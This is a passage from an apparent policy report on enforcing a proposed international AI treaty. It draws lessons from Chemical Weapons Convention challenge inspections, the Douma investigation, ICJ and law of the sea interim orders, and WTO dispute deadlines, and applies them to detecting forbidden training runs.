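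Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. MIRI's book draft instead requires a majority vote in favour. If its council of 15 used the convention's rule, stopping an inspection would take 12 votes. With the accuser and the accused excluded from voting, any two of the other 13 members could let the inspection go ahead by not voting to stop it.

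After the inspectors arrive in the country and before they enter the building, the accused state may dispute the boundary of the site. The convention's annex on *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives it several days to do so.

| Step in a challenge inspection | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Accused state receives notice | At least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country |
| Accused state takes the inspectors to the edge of the site | 36 hours after they arrive |
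| Both sides agree on the boundary | 72 hours after they reach the site |
| Accused state gives access inside | 108 hours after they arrive in the country |
| Inspection ends | 84 hours, unless the accused state agrees to more |
| Inspectors submit the final report | 30 days after the inspection |
| Council decides whether there was a breach | None |

An uncooperative state can keep inspectors outside a site for five days after receiving notice without breaking any time limit. While they wait, the inspectors can watch the exits and take air and soil samples around the site. The final report may come more than five weeks after the notice.

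Even after inspectors enter a site, the accused state can protect its secrets through what the convention calls managed access. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to showing whether particular banned substances are present. It may also let the inspectors pick a sample of buildings instead of seeing them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the accusation. The inspectors report both what they found and how well the state cooperated.

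The Council then reviews the report. Trapp points out that the convention is vague about who decides whether a state is in breach. Some negotiators wanted each government to judge for itself, while others expected the Council to decide. The voting rules suggest that the Council can decide, since it settles matters of substance by a vote of two-thirds of its members, or 28 votes. The Council can ask a state to correct the problem by a set date. The conference can suspend some of the state's rights or recommend collective measures short of force, and either body can take a grave case to the United Nations.

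These arrangements have worked well when a state admits the problem. Russia and the United States knew they would miss the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their chemical weapons. Nobody had to establish any facts, and both governments wanted to finish destroying the weapons. After more than a year of negotiation, members agreed in 2011 that the two countries should set completion dates, report regularly and receive visits from the Council. Trapp notes that the decision used the word "compliance" only twice, to keep the two governments cooperative. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

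### A right that nobody has used

No state has publicly requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect. The United States accused Iran of violations for years, and Cuba accused the United States of violations at its base at Guantánamo Bay, but neither requested a challenge inspection. Trapp wrote in 2019 that members had never used the procedure, and Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, still called the procedure "uncharted territory". The governments worried about Sudan in November 2026 had asked for clarification, a much milder step.

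One explanation is that the threat of an inspection deters governments from cheating, and that routine inspections and quiet talks have settled many doubts. Deterrence may work on some countries, but it didn't stop Syria from using and hiding chemical weapons after joining the convention.

Trapp's explanation for Syria is that governments feared the political risks, and that a first inspection that went badly could have damaged the procedure itself. Other concerns probably add to their reluctance. An accuser has to reveal some of its intelligence, may turn out to be wrong, and may provoke a retaliatory inspection of its own laboratories. If inspectors found nothing because the weapons had been moved, the suspect would look innocent.

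The Council's power to stop an inspection was probably not the main obstacle. When Syria joined in 2013, the Council ordered the secretariat to inspect any further site that a member linked to the Syrian weapons programme, unless the director-general thought it unwarranted or consultations resolved the matter. The Council could not stop such an inspection, but nobody used that procedure either.

The director-general relied on Syria's consent instead. In 2014 he set up a fact-finding mission to investigate reported attacks and another team to check Syria's declaration of its weapons. This let inspectors start work without a formal accusation, but their terms depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would accept. The arrangement also left both teams open to complaints about bias and loose procedures.

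### Douma, from attack to finding

On the evening of 7 April 2018, Syrian government forces were attacking Douma, the last rebel-held town in an area just outside Damascus. According to the OPCW's *Third Report by the Investigation and Identification Team* (2023), a helicopter dropped two cylinders of chlorine on apartment buildings. One broke open on a roof, and the gas killed 43 people in the building below. The town's defenders negotiated their surrender the next morning.

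At the time, no international body had the task of naming those responsible for such an attack. The UN Security Council had created one with the OPCW in 2015, but Russia vetoed its renewal in late 2017 after the body blamed Syrian forces for several attacks. Analysts consulted by the OPCW noticed that reported chemical attacks increased after the body closed. This is weak evidence that the prospect of blame had restrained Syria, because the increase coincided with a major government offensive.

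| Date | Event | Time since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April 2018 | The United States, Britain and France bomb Syrian sites | 7 days |
| 21–25 April 2018 | The fact-finding mission collects samples in Douma | 14–18 days |
| 27 June 2018 | The conference lets the secretariat name perpetrators | 81 days |
| 1 March 2019 | The mission reports that someone used a chemical weapon, probably chlorine | Almost 11 months |
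| June 2019 | The new identification team starts work | About 14 months |
| January 2021 | The team begins its Douma investigation | 2 years 9 months |
| 27 January 2023 | The team names the Syrian air force | 4 years 9½ months |

The three Western governments attacked before the inspectors had taken any samples. A challenge inspection would hardly have been quick enough to prevent this. If a member state had requested one on 8 April, and the ordinary timetable had applied instead of the separate rules for alleged chemical attacks, inspectors might have entered the buildings around 13 April. Their final report might not have been ready until mid-May.

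For 22 months after the fact-finding mission reported, the identification team was either not yet working or investigating other attacks, so much of the later delay had little to do with the difficulty of the evidence. A permanent body with enough staff and the power to assign blame could have saved most of that time. The investigation itself took another two years. The team reviewed more than 19,000 files, 66 witness statements and data from 70 samples, simulated almost 80,000 possible paths for the cylinders, and had two outside institutions drop similar cylinders as a test.

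The team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force was responsible. This is the usual standard of proof for international fact-finding, but it is lower than a criminal court's. The team had no authority to rule that Syria had broken the convention, a decision that remained with the member governments.

Syria had already lost its right to vote over different attacks. In April 2020 the team blamed the Syrian air force, in its first report, for using sarin and chlorine on the village of Latamenah in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes this as the first time the secretariat had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. That July the Council voted to give Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and take other steps, with 29 votes in favor, one more than required.

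The conference suspended Syria on 21 April 2021, just over four years after the Latamenah attacks. Syria could no longer vote, stand for the Council or hold office in the organisation, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The penalty was mild for the use of nerve gas, and President Bashar al-Assad's government did not give up its hidden weapons to regain its voting rights.

### Objections to the team and its evidence

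Russia's main legal objection was that the conference had no power to create the identification team. The conference had done so by 82 votes to 24, and some members regard that decision as an amendment to the convention, which would have required a different procedure. When the team asked Russia in 2022 for information about Douma, Russia replied that the decision was *ultra vires* (beyond the conference's powers) and that it therefore had no duty to cooperate.

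The OPCW relies on the conference's general power to oversee the convention and review compliance. Trapp considers the decision legally binding. The OPCW's case seems stronger, since the team only establishes facts and leaves any finding of breach to governments. But judges could settle this question from documents, as they could have settled the argument over Iran and snapback. The convention allows the conference or the Council to ask the World Court for an advisory opinion, with the UN General Assembly's permission, but neither has done so.

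Syria and Russia also claimed that rebels and rescue workers had staged the attack with Western help. The team examined several versions of this claim, including that someone had brought in bodies from elsewhere, placed the cylinders by hand or spread household bleach to imitate chlorine. It asked both governments for evidence, but Syria did not reply and Russia supplied none. The team found no concrete information to support any version.

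Other critics dispute the science. Two former OPCW inspectors challenged the fact-finding mission's report, and the organisation replied that the two had not seen all the evidence. In *The Continuing Deception Over the Douma Alleged Chemical Weapons Attack*, Robinson summarises objections by Berlin Group 21 and accuses the OPCW of a cover-up. The identification team had tried to address such doubts by using outside experts, most of them new to the case, and two independently built models of how the gas spread.

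The team's finding is more convincing than the staging theory, but the team had to work with serious gaps in the evidence. Syria never let it visit Douma, and in July 2021 Syria reported that the two cylinders, which it had promised to keep safe, had been destroyed. Russian officers had visited one of the buildings on 9 April 2018, 12 days before the OPCW took samples. A suspect that controls the site can cause gaps like these and then cite them as reasons for doubt.

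### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government opened the country to inspectors. According to a Syrian representative quoted by the Jordanian outlet Ammon News, OPCW staff made seven visits in 2025, inspecting 23 suspected sites, collecting more than 6,000 documents and taking over 30 samples. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets (Naharnet, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). By September the Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

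The bombs are strong evidence that Assad's government lied in its declaration, although they don't prove who attacked Douma. Their discovery also indicates how much inspectors depend on the host government. The OPCW had worked in Syria for a decade under Assad and suspected that the declaration was incomplete, but finding these weapons required a change of government.

The Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026. According to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, it decided by consensus, which would have been hard to imagine while Assad was in power.

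The destruction work may now stop for lack of money. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported on 23 November that the OPCW lacks a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States has not paid its full contribution for 2026. Dallafior told staff that operations would pause in December. No member has a veto on the Council, but the largest contributor can still halt inspections by not paying.

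### Chemical traces and computer records

Parts of the convention would suit an AI treaty well, especially the rule that an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects. The convention also covers chemicals with lawful uses, such as chlorine, which factories need. Chlorine counts as a weapon only when someone makes or keeps it for a forbidden purpose. AI chips present the same difficulty, since the same cluster can be used to train a forbidden model or to forecast the weather.

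The Convention's ways of gathering evidence are harder to apply to an AI treaty. The Douma investigators began with 43 named victims, videos, and samples that still held chemical evidence two weeks after the attack. The undeclared bombs were still there after more than a decade. A secret training run may have no victims and no witnesses outside the laboratory. When it ends, the operator can delete the records and use the same chips for lawful work.

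Some evidence would remain. At 700 watts each, the 1,900 chips that could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in six days would use about 190 megawatt-hours, roughly as much electricity as 18 American homes use in a year. The power company's records would show this use, but a large weather simulation could produce similar records. Purchase records and employees might reveal more. The finished model would be the best evidence, if experts could find it, because they could estimate the computation used to train it from its size and training data.

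But a model is easy to remove. One with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and fits on a USB stick. Inspectors under the convention may check vehicles leaving a site, but not the people who leave or their private cars. MIRI's book draft would allow searches of people too, but someone could still send the model abroad over the internet during five days of argument about the boundary.

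Managed access would also need different rules. A chemical plant can log off its computers without hiding the chemicals in its tanks, but a data centre's computers hold most of the evidence. Inspectors would have to examine some of the code and records, and the operator could reasonably fear that they might steal a valuable model.

For these reasons, an AI inspectorate could not rely on collecting samples afterwards. It would need records made while the chips were running, such as logs of their use and regular digital fingerprints of the model, stored where the operator could not alter them. An AI treaty could make the absence of these records a breach in itself. Inspectors could then establish a breach without knowing what the chips had computed, though they would still have to find the chips.

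## Fast interim orders and slow judgments at the World Court and the Law of the Sea Tribunal

A court can issue an interim order before anyone has finished investigating. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), or World Court, once issued one a day after Germany asked for it. But the ICJ ruled on The Gambia's charge of genocide in November 2026, seven years after The Gambia brought the case. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which sits in Hamburg and applies the UN's 1982 sea convention, usually takes about five weeks to issue an interim order. An AI treaty could provide for interim orders as fast as these, but it is much less certain that governments would obey them, since several have defied one court or the other.

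### The test for an interim order

The World Court (ICJ) can make an interim order before it knows which side is right. *Ukraine v. Russian Federation* (2022) sets out the conditions. The treaty clause the applicant relies on must appear to give the court jurisdiction, though the judges needn't be certain that it does. The right the applicant claims must be plausible, and the order must protect that right. There must also be a real and imminent risk that irreparable harm will occur before the final judgment. The judges make no definitive findings of fact at this stage.

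The World Court's judges have not been consistent about how much evidence makes a claim plausible. In some cases they have asked little more than whether the treaty could give the applicant the right it claims. But in 2017 they refused Ukraine an order under a treaty against financing terrorism, because it had offered too little evidence that anyone had supplied the money or weapons with terrorism in mind. An AI treaty that limited training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP would plainly give every member a right to have the limit respected. If judges also wanted evidence that a forbidden training run was under way, satellite pictures of power lines and cooling equipment might not be enough.

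### Why the orders bind

Until 2001, a government could argue that the World Court's interim orders were only advice, because the court's statute lets it "indicate" measures, a word that *Provisional Measures by the ICJ* (2002) calls rather weak. That year, the court ruled that the orders are binding in a case about two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand. Arizona had sentenced them to death without telling them that they could ask the German consulate for help.

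Arizona executed Karl LaGrand in February 1999. Germany sued the United States at the World Court on 2 March, the day before his brother Walter was due to be executed, and on 3 March the court ordered a delay without holding a hearing. American government lawyers told the US Supreme Court that the order wasn't binding, the Supreme Court declined to step in, and Arizona executed Walter the same day (UN News, *World Court finds US breached obligations to Germany in LaGrand brothers case*, 2001).

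Germany carried on with the case. In June 2001, more than two years after Walter LaGrand's execution, the World Court held for the first time that its interim orders are legally binding (ICJ press release, *The Court finds that the United States has breached its obligations*, 2001). The judges reasoned that they could not settle disputes properly if one side were free to destroy what the case was about before they ruled.

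The court could issue the LaGrand order in one day because nobody disputed the facts. Arizona had announced the date of the execution, and the harm would obviously be permanent. A judge asked to stop a secret training run would have neither an announced date nor an obviously permanent harm to rely on, although a run that its developer had declared in advance would be closer to the LaGrand case.

### Ukraine v. Russia: 18 days to an order

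Ukraine could not sue Russia over the February 2022 invasion itself, because Russia has never accepted the World Court's jurisdiction in general. But both countries had joined the Genocide Convention, which lets either side take a dispute about the convention to the court. The Soviet Union at first opted out of that clause, then withdrew its objection in 1989. Ukraine argued that Russia was using a false accusation of genocide to justify the war.

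Ukraine filed the case at 9.30 p.m. on 26 February, two days after the invasion began. On 1 March the court's president wrote to Russia, asking it to act in a way that would let any later order take effect. Such a letter is the fastest step open to the court, but it isn't an order. The judges heard Ukraine on 7 March, and on 16 March they voted 13 to two to order Russia to suspend its military operations, with the Russian and Chinese judges dissenting.

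Russia stayed away from the hearing, but its ambassador sent a written statement that reached the court shortly after the hearing closed, and the judges took it into account. They also repeated their rule that a state cannot block an order, or weaken its validity, by refusing to appear. An AI treaty would need this rule, though a court that proceeds without a government must also do without that government's technical evidence.

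The judges had no evidence to support Russia's accusation, and in the order they called it "doubtful" that the Genocide Convention lets one state use force inside another to stop an alleged genocide. MIRI's Article XII avoids that doubt by explicitly authorising force against AI projects. A treaty that banned dangerous AI but did not mention force would probably give an attacker no more legal justification than the Genocide Convention gave Russia.

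The Kremlin rejected the order the next day. Its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, argued that the court's work depends on consent and that "there can be no consent here", according to Interfax's *Russia can't accept Int'l Court of Justice order to halt operation*. Russia had consented in advance when it accepted the convention's disputes clause. Its foreign ministry made the better argument that the clause did not cover this dispute.

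The judges later accepted much of that argument. In February 2024 they found that they had no jurisdiction over the claim that Russia had broken the convention by invading on a false pretext. The only claim left was Ukraine's request for a declaration that there was no credible evidence that it had committed genocide. The 2022 order to stop fighting, which Russia had ignored for almost two years, protected a right that the court could no longer rule on, so the order probably lost its legal basis.

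In December 2025 the court voted 11 to 4 to admit eight counter-claims in which Russia accuses Ukraine of genocide and related breaches. Donets, Bezhanishvili and colleagues object in *ICJ's Recent Order in Ukraine v Russia Genocide Case* (2026) that Russia may now use the case to seek findings of responsibility against Ukraine, while Ukraine can no longer seek them against Russia. They work for an organisation that supports legal action over the invasion, but four judges also dissented. The majority reasoned that the claims should be decided together because both sides were asking whether Ukraine had committed genocide in the same region. That is reasonable, but it will add years. Russia has until 7 December 2027 to file its next arguments, according to ZN.UA's *Russia's counterclaim at the International Court of Justice*, so a final judgment before 2028 is very unlikely.

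An AI treaty could avoid much of this trouble with a wider disputes clause. If the clause covered only the limits on training, a state whose data centre had been bombed might have to do as Ukraine did and present its complaint about the attack as one about something else.

### The Gambia v. Myanmar: seven years to a judgment

In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 730,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. The Gambia, a small West African country backed by the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention on 11 November 2019. On 23 January 2020, 73 days later, the World Court unanimously ordered Myanmar to take all measures within its power to prevent genocide, to preserve evidence and to report regularly on its compliance.

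In its judgment of 19 November 2026, the court found that Myanmar had committed genocide, the first time it had held a state responsible for that crime. The court spent little of the seven years deciding the case after the evidence was in.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the start of the case to a ruling that the court had jurisdiction | 2 years 8 months |
| Further written arguments | 2 years 5 months |
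| Wait for the main hearing | Just over a year |
| Hearing and deliberation | 10 months |

A court with few cases and firm deadlines could have saved much of this time. It could have heard the objections to jurisdiction together with the main arguments, and it could have avoided making two governments wait a year for a hearing. But Myanmar was entitled to answer a charge of genocide fully, and the judges had to review testimony about attacks on many villages. To establish genocidal intent, they asked whether such intent was the only reasonable explanation of Myanmar's conduct. An AI court that had to establish what a laboratory intended would face a similarly slow inquiry, which is one argument for limits based on numbers of chips or operations.

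In July 2022 the World Court ruled that The Gambia could sue Myanmar under the Genocide Convention even though The Gambia had suffered no harm itself. The judges held that every party to the convention has a common interest in preventing genocide, so any of them may sue another. If an AI treaty created the same kind of shared obligation, Brazil could sue over a forbidden training run in the United States or China.

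The interim order seems to have had a limited effect. Myanmar filed compliance reports, but five years later the Burmese Rohingya Organisation UK, an advocacy group, accused the army of still breaking the order, according to JURIST's *Myanmar military continues genocidal practices against Rohingya despite ICJ order* (2025). The court itself found that Myanmar had failed to preserve evidence as ordered, according to *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar* by the IIMM, a UN body that collects evidence of crimes in Myanmar. The judges gave considerable weight to the IIMM's witness statements and reports. They could do so because investigators outside Myanmar's control had gathered the material, which is a further reason to keep a data centre's logs out of its operator's control.

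Myanmar has not accepted the judgment, which requires it to let the Rohingya return safely, prosecute suspects, pay compensation and report to the court within two years. Reuters' *Myanmar Says It Will Not Fully Comply With ICJ Genocide Orders* (2026) reports that on 25 November President Min Aung Hlaing, who commanded the army in 2017, said Myanmar would not comply with requirements it considered "inappropriate", without specifying them. His government has stressed that six of the 15 judges dissented. The next step would be the Security Council, where China and Russia hold vetoes. Both have close ties to Myanmar, and Associated Press' *Myanmar vows to defy ‘inappropriate’ measures in Rohingya genocide ruling* (2026) describes their support for Min Aung Hlaing's government.

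### Whaling, and how judges handle disputed science

An AI court would often have to choose between rival scientists. The World Court had to do so in *Whaling in the Antarctic*, which Australia brought against Japan on 31 May 2010. Commercial whaling was banned, but the 1946 whaling convention lets states kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan planned to kill 50 fin whales, 50 humpbacks and about 850 minke whales a year under its Antarctic programme. Australia argued that the research was a cover for commercial whaling.

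The judges asked whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable in relation to its stated aims, which they could examine without training in biology. They avoided ruling on whether the science was good. Australia called two scientists and Japan called one, and the other side's lawyers cross-examined each of them. Japan's expert conceded that the programme's researchers had not always explained clearly how they chose the number of whales.

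That number was the weak point in Japan's case. Japan had killed only 103 minke whales in the 2012–13 season, and 18 fin whales and no humpbacks in the whole programme, but had not changed the programme's aims to match. It had also given little thought to research methods that don't kill whales. On 31 March 2014, three years and ten months after Australia applied, the court ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the permits were not for scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke them.

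The same reasoning would apply to the undeclared site whose owner claims to be forecasting the weather. Judges could ask whether a weather service needs that many chips, why it uses them at those hours and where the forecasts have gone, without having to assess the forecasts themselves. The method works less well when a laboratory states its purpose honestly and the dispute is about how dangerous its model is, because the judges would then have to evaluate the science.

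Cross-examination was an improvement on the court's earlier practice. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, both governments had their scientists speak as part of their legal teams, so opposing lawyers could not question them as witnesses. The court complained about this in its judgment, and two dissenting judges thought it should have appointed its own experts, as its statute allows. The sea convention also lets a court seat at least two scientists beside the judges, without a vote. Courts have rarely, if ever, used that power, but AI cases might justify using it.

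Japan obeyed the judgment at first and cancelled its next Antarctic hunt. In October 2015 it excluded disputes about marine wildlife from its acceptance of the World Court's jurisdiction. Two months later its ships went back to the Antarctic under a new research programme, with a quota of 333 minke whales a year. Japan stopped hunting there in 2019, when it left the whaling convention and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. A laboratory ordered to close a project could likewise reopen it with a smaller budget and a different name.

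### Cases that fail before they start

In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear bombs, filed claims at the World Court against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only the claims against Britain, India and Pakistan could proceed, because the other six states had not accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction and did not agree to be sued.

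The court dismissed all three cases on 5 October 2016, almost two and a half years after the Marshall Islands filed them, without considering whether the states had broken any obligation. It held that no legal dispute had existed when the cases began, because the three governments could not have known that the Marshall Islands opposed their conduct specifically. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. A future complainant can easily avoid this problem by sending a formal accusation first, and MIRI's drafts already require one.

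Britain, India and Pakistan are the only nuclear powers that accept the court's compulsory jurisdiction by a general declaration. The Dutch Treaty Database lists Britain and Pakistan, and the Centre for International Law's *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the ICJ* (2019) includes India. France withdrew its declaration in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand sued it over nuclear tests in the Pacific, and Israel withdrew its own in 1985. Russia and North Korea have never made a declaration, and the United States and China have none in force.

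The three remaining declarations would be of little use in a dispute over military AI. In 2017 Britain excluded cases about nuclear weapons unless the other four permanent members of the Security Council took part. Pakistan's declaration excludes matters of national security, and India's excludes disputes connected with hostilities or self-defence. Governments can narrow their consent to jurisdiction after a bad experience, as Britain and Japan did, so an AI treaty would need a jurisdiction clause that members could not change on their own.

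### The Hamburg tribunal's short deadlines

The Law of the Sea Tribunal is quickest when one state has detained another's ship. A coastal state that arrests a foreign vessel for illegal fishing or pollution must release it promptly once the owner posts a reasonable bond. If it refuses, the ship's flag state can apply to the tribunal ten days after the arrest. The tribunal's rules require a hearing within 15 days of the application and a judgment within 14 days after the hearing.

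Japan used this procedure on 6 July 2007 for the *Hoshinmaru*, a fishing boat held by Russia. The tribunal ruled 31 days later, on 6 August. It cut the bond from 22 million roubles to 10 million, Japan paid, and Russia released the boat that month. Also on 6 August, Japan lost a second case, over the *Tomimaru*, because Russian courts had already confiscated that boat and Russia's Supreme Court had rejected the last appeal while the tribunal was deliberating. A government facing an AI court could likewise try to defeat a case by getting a quick ruling from its own judges, unless the treaty gave that ruling no effect.

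Short deadlines work for these cases because the judges mostly have to set a sum of money. The tribunal can't investigate a complicated accusation in a month, but the sea convention allows it to make an interim order while others prepare to investigate. Many sea disputes go to arbitrators, and the parties may take months to choose them. If the parties can't agree within two weeks on who should hear a request for interim measures, either can take the request to the tribunal. The tribunal may then make an order if the future arbitrators appear to have jurisdiction and the matter can't wait for them.

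The convention also created a specialist court inside the tribunal, the Seabed Disputes Chamber, where 11 of the tribunal's 21 judges handle disputes about mining on the deep seabed, outside any country's control. Mining companies can appear before it as well as states, and they can sue the International Seabed Authority, which grants the contracts, for breaking a contract or exceeding its powers. The chamber can't replace the Authority's policy choices with its own. In 2011, nine months after the Authority asked for its opinion, the chamber advised that a government sponsoring a mining company must take reasonable steps to make it obey the rules, but isn't automatically liable for everything the company does. The same question of liability would arise for governments that host AI laboratories.

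### The Arctic Sunrise

On 19 September 2013 Russian forces boarded the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Dutch-registered Greenpeace ship, after activists had tried to climb a Russian oil platform. Russia detained all 30 people on board and charged them with piracy, which it later reduced to hooliganism. The Netherlands began arbitration on 4 October, waited the required two weeks and went to the Law of the Sea Tribunal on 21 October.

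Russia refused to take part. When it joined the sea convention, it had opted out of compulsory rulings on some law enforcement, and it argued that the arrest fell under that exception. The tribunal replied that the exception covers only fishing and marine research. On 22 November, it ordered Russia to release the ship and everyone on it for a bond of €3.6 million. The order came 32 days after the Netherlands requested it and seven weeks after the arbitration began.

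Russia rejected the order, although its own courts had begun releasing the crew on bail four days earlier. In December the Russian parliament passed an amnesty that covered the crew, and the last foreign members left Russia by the end of the month. Russia released the ship on 6 June 2014, more than six months after the order. The arbitrators later ruled for the Netherlands and awarded about €5.4 million in damages. In 2019 the two governments settled for €2.7 million, which Russia paid.

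### The Kerch Strait and the military exception

The sea convention also lets states opt out of compulsory rulings on "military activities", and Russia, China and Ukraine have all done so. On 25 November 2018 Russian coastguard ships fired on three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait, beside Crimea, and seized them with 24 servicemen on board. Ukraine asked the tribunal for an interim order on 16 April 2019. Russia did not attend the hearing but argued in writing that a clash between armed ships was plainly military.

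The tribunal disagreed, at least provisionally. It looked at what Russia had done as well as the kind of ships involved. Russian ships had fired while making an arrest, and Russia was prosecuting the sailors in its civilian courts for crossing its border illegally. On 25 May, 39 days after the request, the judges voted 19 to one to order Russia to release the ships and sailors. Russia returned the sailors on 7 September in a prisoner exchange, and the ships on 18 November.

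The arbitrators took a narrower view of their jurisdiction in 2022. They found that the confrontation at sea had included military activities they could not judge, though they kept jurisdiction over some of what followed the arrests. As in Ukraine's genocide case, the interim order had rested partly on jurisdiction that a later ruling rejected. Judges who must decide within weeks whether they have jurisdiction will sometimes get it wrong, and in this case the 24 sailors had already gone home by the time the arbitrators ruled.

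A military exception could weaken an AI treaty more than it weakens the law of the sea, because armies would use many of the most capable models. Governments might also ask for a general security exception like the one in trade law. The Kerch order suggests that judges can decide for themselves whether an activity is military, but a laboratory on an army base would give them much less evidence of a non-military purpose than the criminal trial did in that case.

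### China's refusal in the South China Sea

The Philippines began arbitration against China on 22 January 2013 over China's claims to most of the South China Sea. China refused to take part, so the president of the Law of the Sea Tribunal chose the arbitrators whom China should have helped to appoint. Under the sea convention a party's absence does not stop a case, but the arbitrators must satisfy themselves that they have jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded. China had published a paper arguing that the arbitrators lacked jurisdiction, and they treated it as a formal objection. They also hired specialists in coral reefs and navigation to check evidence that China might otherwise have challenged.

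China's own statements weakened its protection under the military exception. It had repeatedly described the artificial islands it was building on disputed reefs as mainly civilian. The arbitrators accepted that description and ruled on the construction. They declined to rule on a standoff between Chinese ships and a small Philippine garrison because they considered it military. A government that had said its data centre was for weather forecasting might similarly find it hard to claim a military exception later.

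The award came on 12 July 2016, almost three and a half years after the case began, and went largely against China, which called it null and void. China had built about 12.8 square kilometres of new land, most of it while the case was under way. The arbitrators found that this had caused permanent harm to the reefs and had made the dispute worse. The Philippines never asked for an interim order to stop the building. China would probably have ignored one, but by the time of the award the building was almost finished.

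### Whether the orders changed anything

| Case | Request to interim order | Start of case to main ruling | What the respondent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaGrand | 1 day | 2 years 4 months | Executed LaGrand the same day |
| Ukraine v. Russia | 18 days | None after 4 years 9 months | Continued the invasion |
| The Gambia v. Myanmar | 73 days | 7 years | Filed reports, but failed to preserve evidence |
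| Whaling in the Antarctic | None requested | 3 years 10 months | Cancelled one hunt, then started a new programme |
| Marshall Islands | None requested | Dismissed after 2 years 5 months | Had nothing to obey |
| *Hoshinmaru* | Not needed | 31 days | Released the boat that month |
| *Arctic Sunrise* | 32 days | 1 year 10 months | Let the crew leave within 6 weeks, and the ship after 6½ months |
| Kerch Strait | 39 days | Jurisdiction ruling after 3 years 3 months | Returned the sailors after 15 weeks, and the ships after 25 |
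| South China Sea | None requested | Almost 3½ years | Rejected the award |

Of the rulings here, only those on the *Hoshinmaru* and on whaling clearly changed what a government did. Russia had been demanding more than twice the bond it accepted after the ruling, and Japan would otherwise have sent its whaling fleet south as usual.

The two later releases by Russia are harder to interpret. Its amnesty of December 2013 marked the constitution's 20th anniversary and also freed thousands of Russians, two months before Russia hosted the Winter Olympics. The sailors came home because Ukraine's new president, Volodymyr Zelensky, negotiated an exchange of 35 prisoners on each side. In both cases Russia had its own reasons to release people, and it never admitted to obeying the tribunal. The orders may have added pressure or made the releases easier to arrange, or they may have made no difference.

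What each state had to give up explains much of the pattern. Russia gave up one fishing boat and Japan one season's hunting, whereas obeying the World Court in 2022 would have meant abandoning an invasion. Arizona is an exception, since it would have lost almost nothing by a short delay, but American officials did not then believe the order was binding. What a government would give up by obeying an AI court would depend on the order. It might well accept a two-week pause in a training run that it considered harmless, or hand over copies of its logs. If it believed the run would give it a decisive advantage, it would have a strong reason to carry on, as Russia did in Ukraine.

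## Compulsory trade rulings at the World Trade Organization and how they were blocked

China, Russia and the United States have not given the World Court general authority over their disputes, but all three accepted something close to it for trade when they joined the World Trade Organization (WTO). Any WTO member can bring a trade complaint against any other, and the accused government can't refuse the case. From 1995 until 2019 it couldn't block the ruling either. That changed when the United States disabled the appeals stage by blocking the appointment of new judges.

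### From complaint to retaliation

Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994), a government with a complaint must first ask the other government for consultations. If they haven't settled after 60 days, or 20 in urgent cases, it can request a panel, usually of three people who sit only for that case. The accused government can block the first request, but at the next meeting of the Dispute Settlement Body, which includes every WTO member, the panel goes ahead unless every member present, including the complainant, agrees to stop it. If the two sides can't agree on panellists within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's director-general to choose them. A government therefore can't stall by rejecting every name, as it could with the inspectors in MIRI's book draft.

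Members must also adopt the panel's ruling unless they all object or one side appeals. An appeal covers only points of law and is heard by three of the seven members of the Appellate Body, a standing group who act as judges. Members must then adopt the result unless they all object, so a losing government could not block it without the winner's agreement.

The losing member should comply at once or, if that isn't feasible, within a reasonable period, normally no more than 15 months. If it still doesn't comply, the complainant may retaliate by withdrawing trade benefits equal to the harm suffered, usually by raising tariffs. Members must authorise this unless they all object, and arbitrators settle any dispute over the amount.

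No WTO member may decide for itself that another has broken the rules and retaliate on that basis. The United States accepted this limit in return for rulings with firm deadlines. Brewster (2011) recounts in *The Remedy Gap* that Europe and Japan wanted to stop the United States from imposing sanctions on its own judgement, as it did under Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974, while the United States wanted a system that could credibly threaten sanctions. MIRI's Article XII involves no such bargain, since a state may attack without waiting for a ruling.

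### Deadlines and real cases

In *Cracks in the 'Crown Jewel'* (2018), the Indian trade lawyer Jayant Raghu Ram compared 188 panel cases between 1995 and June 2018 with the deadlines. Panels in the late 1990s overran the nine-month limit by 87 days on average. None of the 23 panels from 2015 onwards met the limit, and their average overrun was 420 days, a provisional figure because seven of those cases were unfinished when Ram counted. Bacchus and Lester (2019), in *Trade Justice Delayed Is Trade Justice Denied*, give figures for the later stages.

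| Stage | Limit in the rules | Length in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the panellists | 30 days, if a party goes to the director-general at once | 99 days on average, 2015–18 |
| Panel report, counted from the panel's creation | 9 months | About 23 months on average, 2015–18 |
| Appeal | 60 days, or 90 at most | 117 to 170 days in ten appeals from January 2015 |
| Time to comply, when arbitrators set it | 15 months as a guideline | 11½ months on average |

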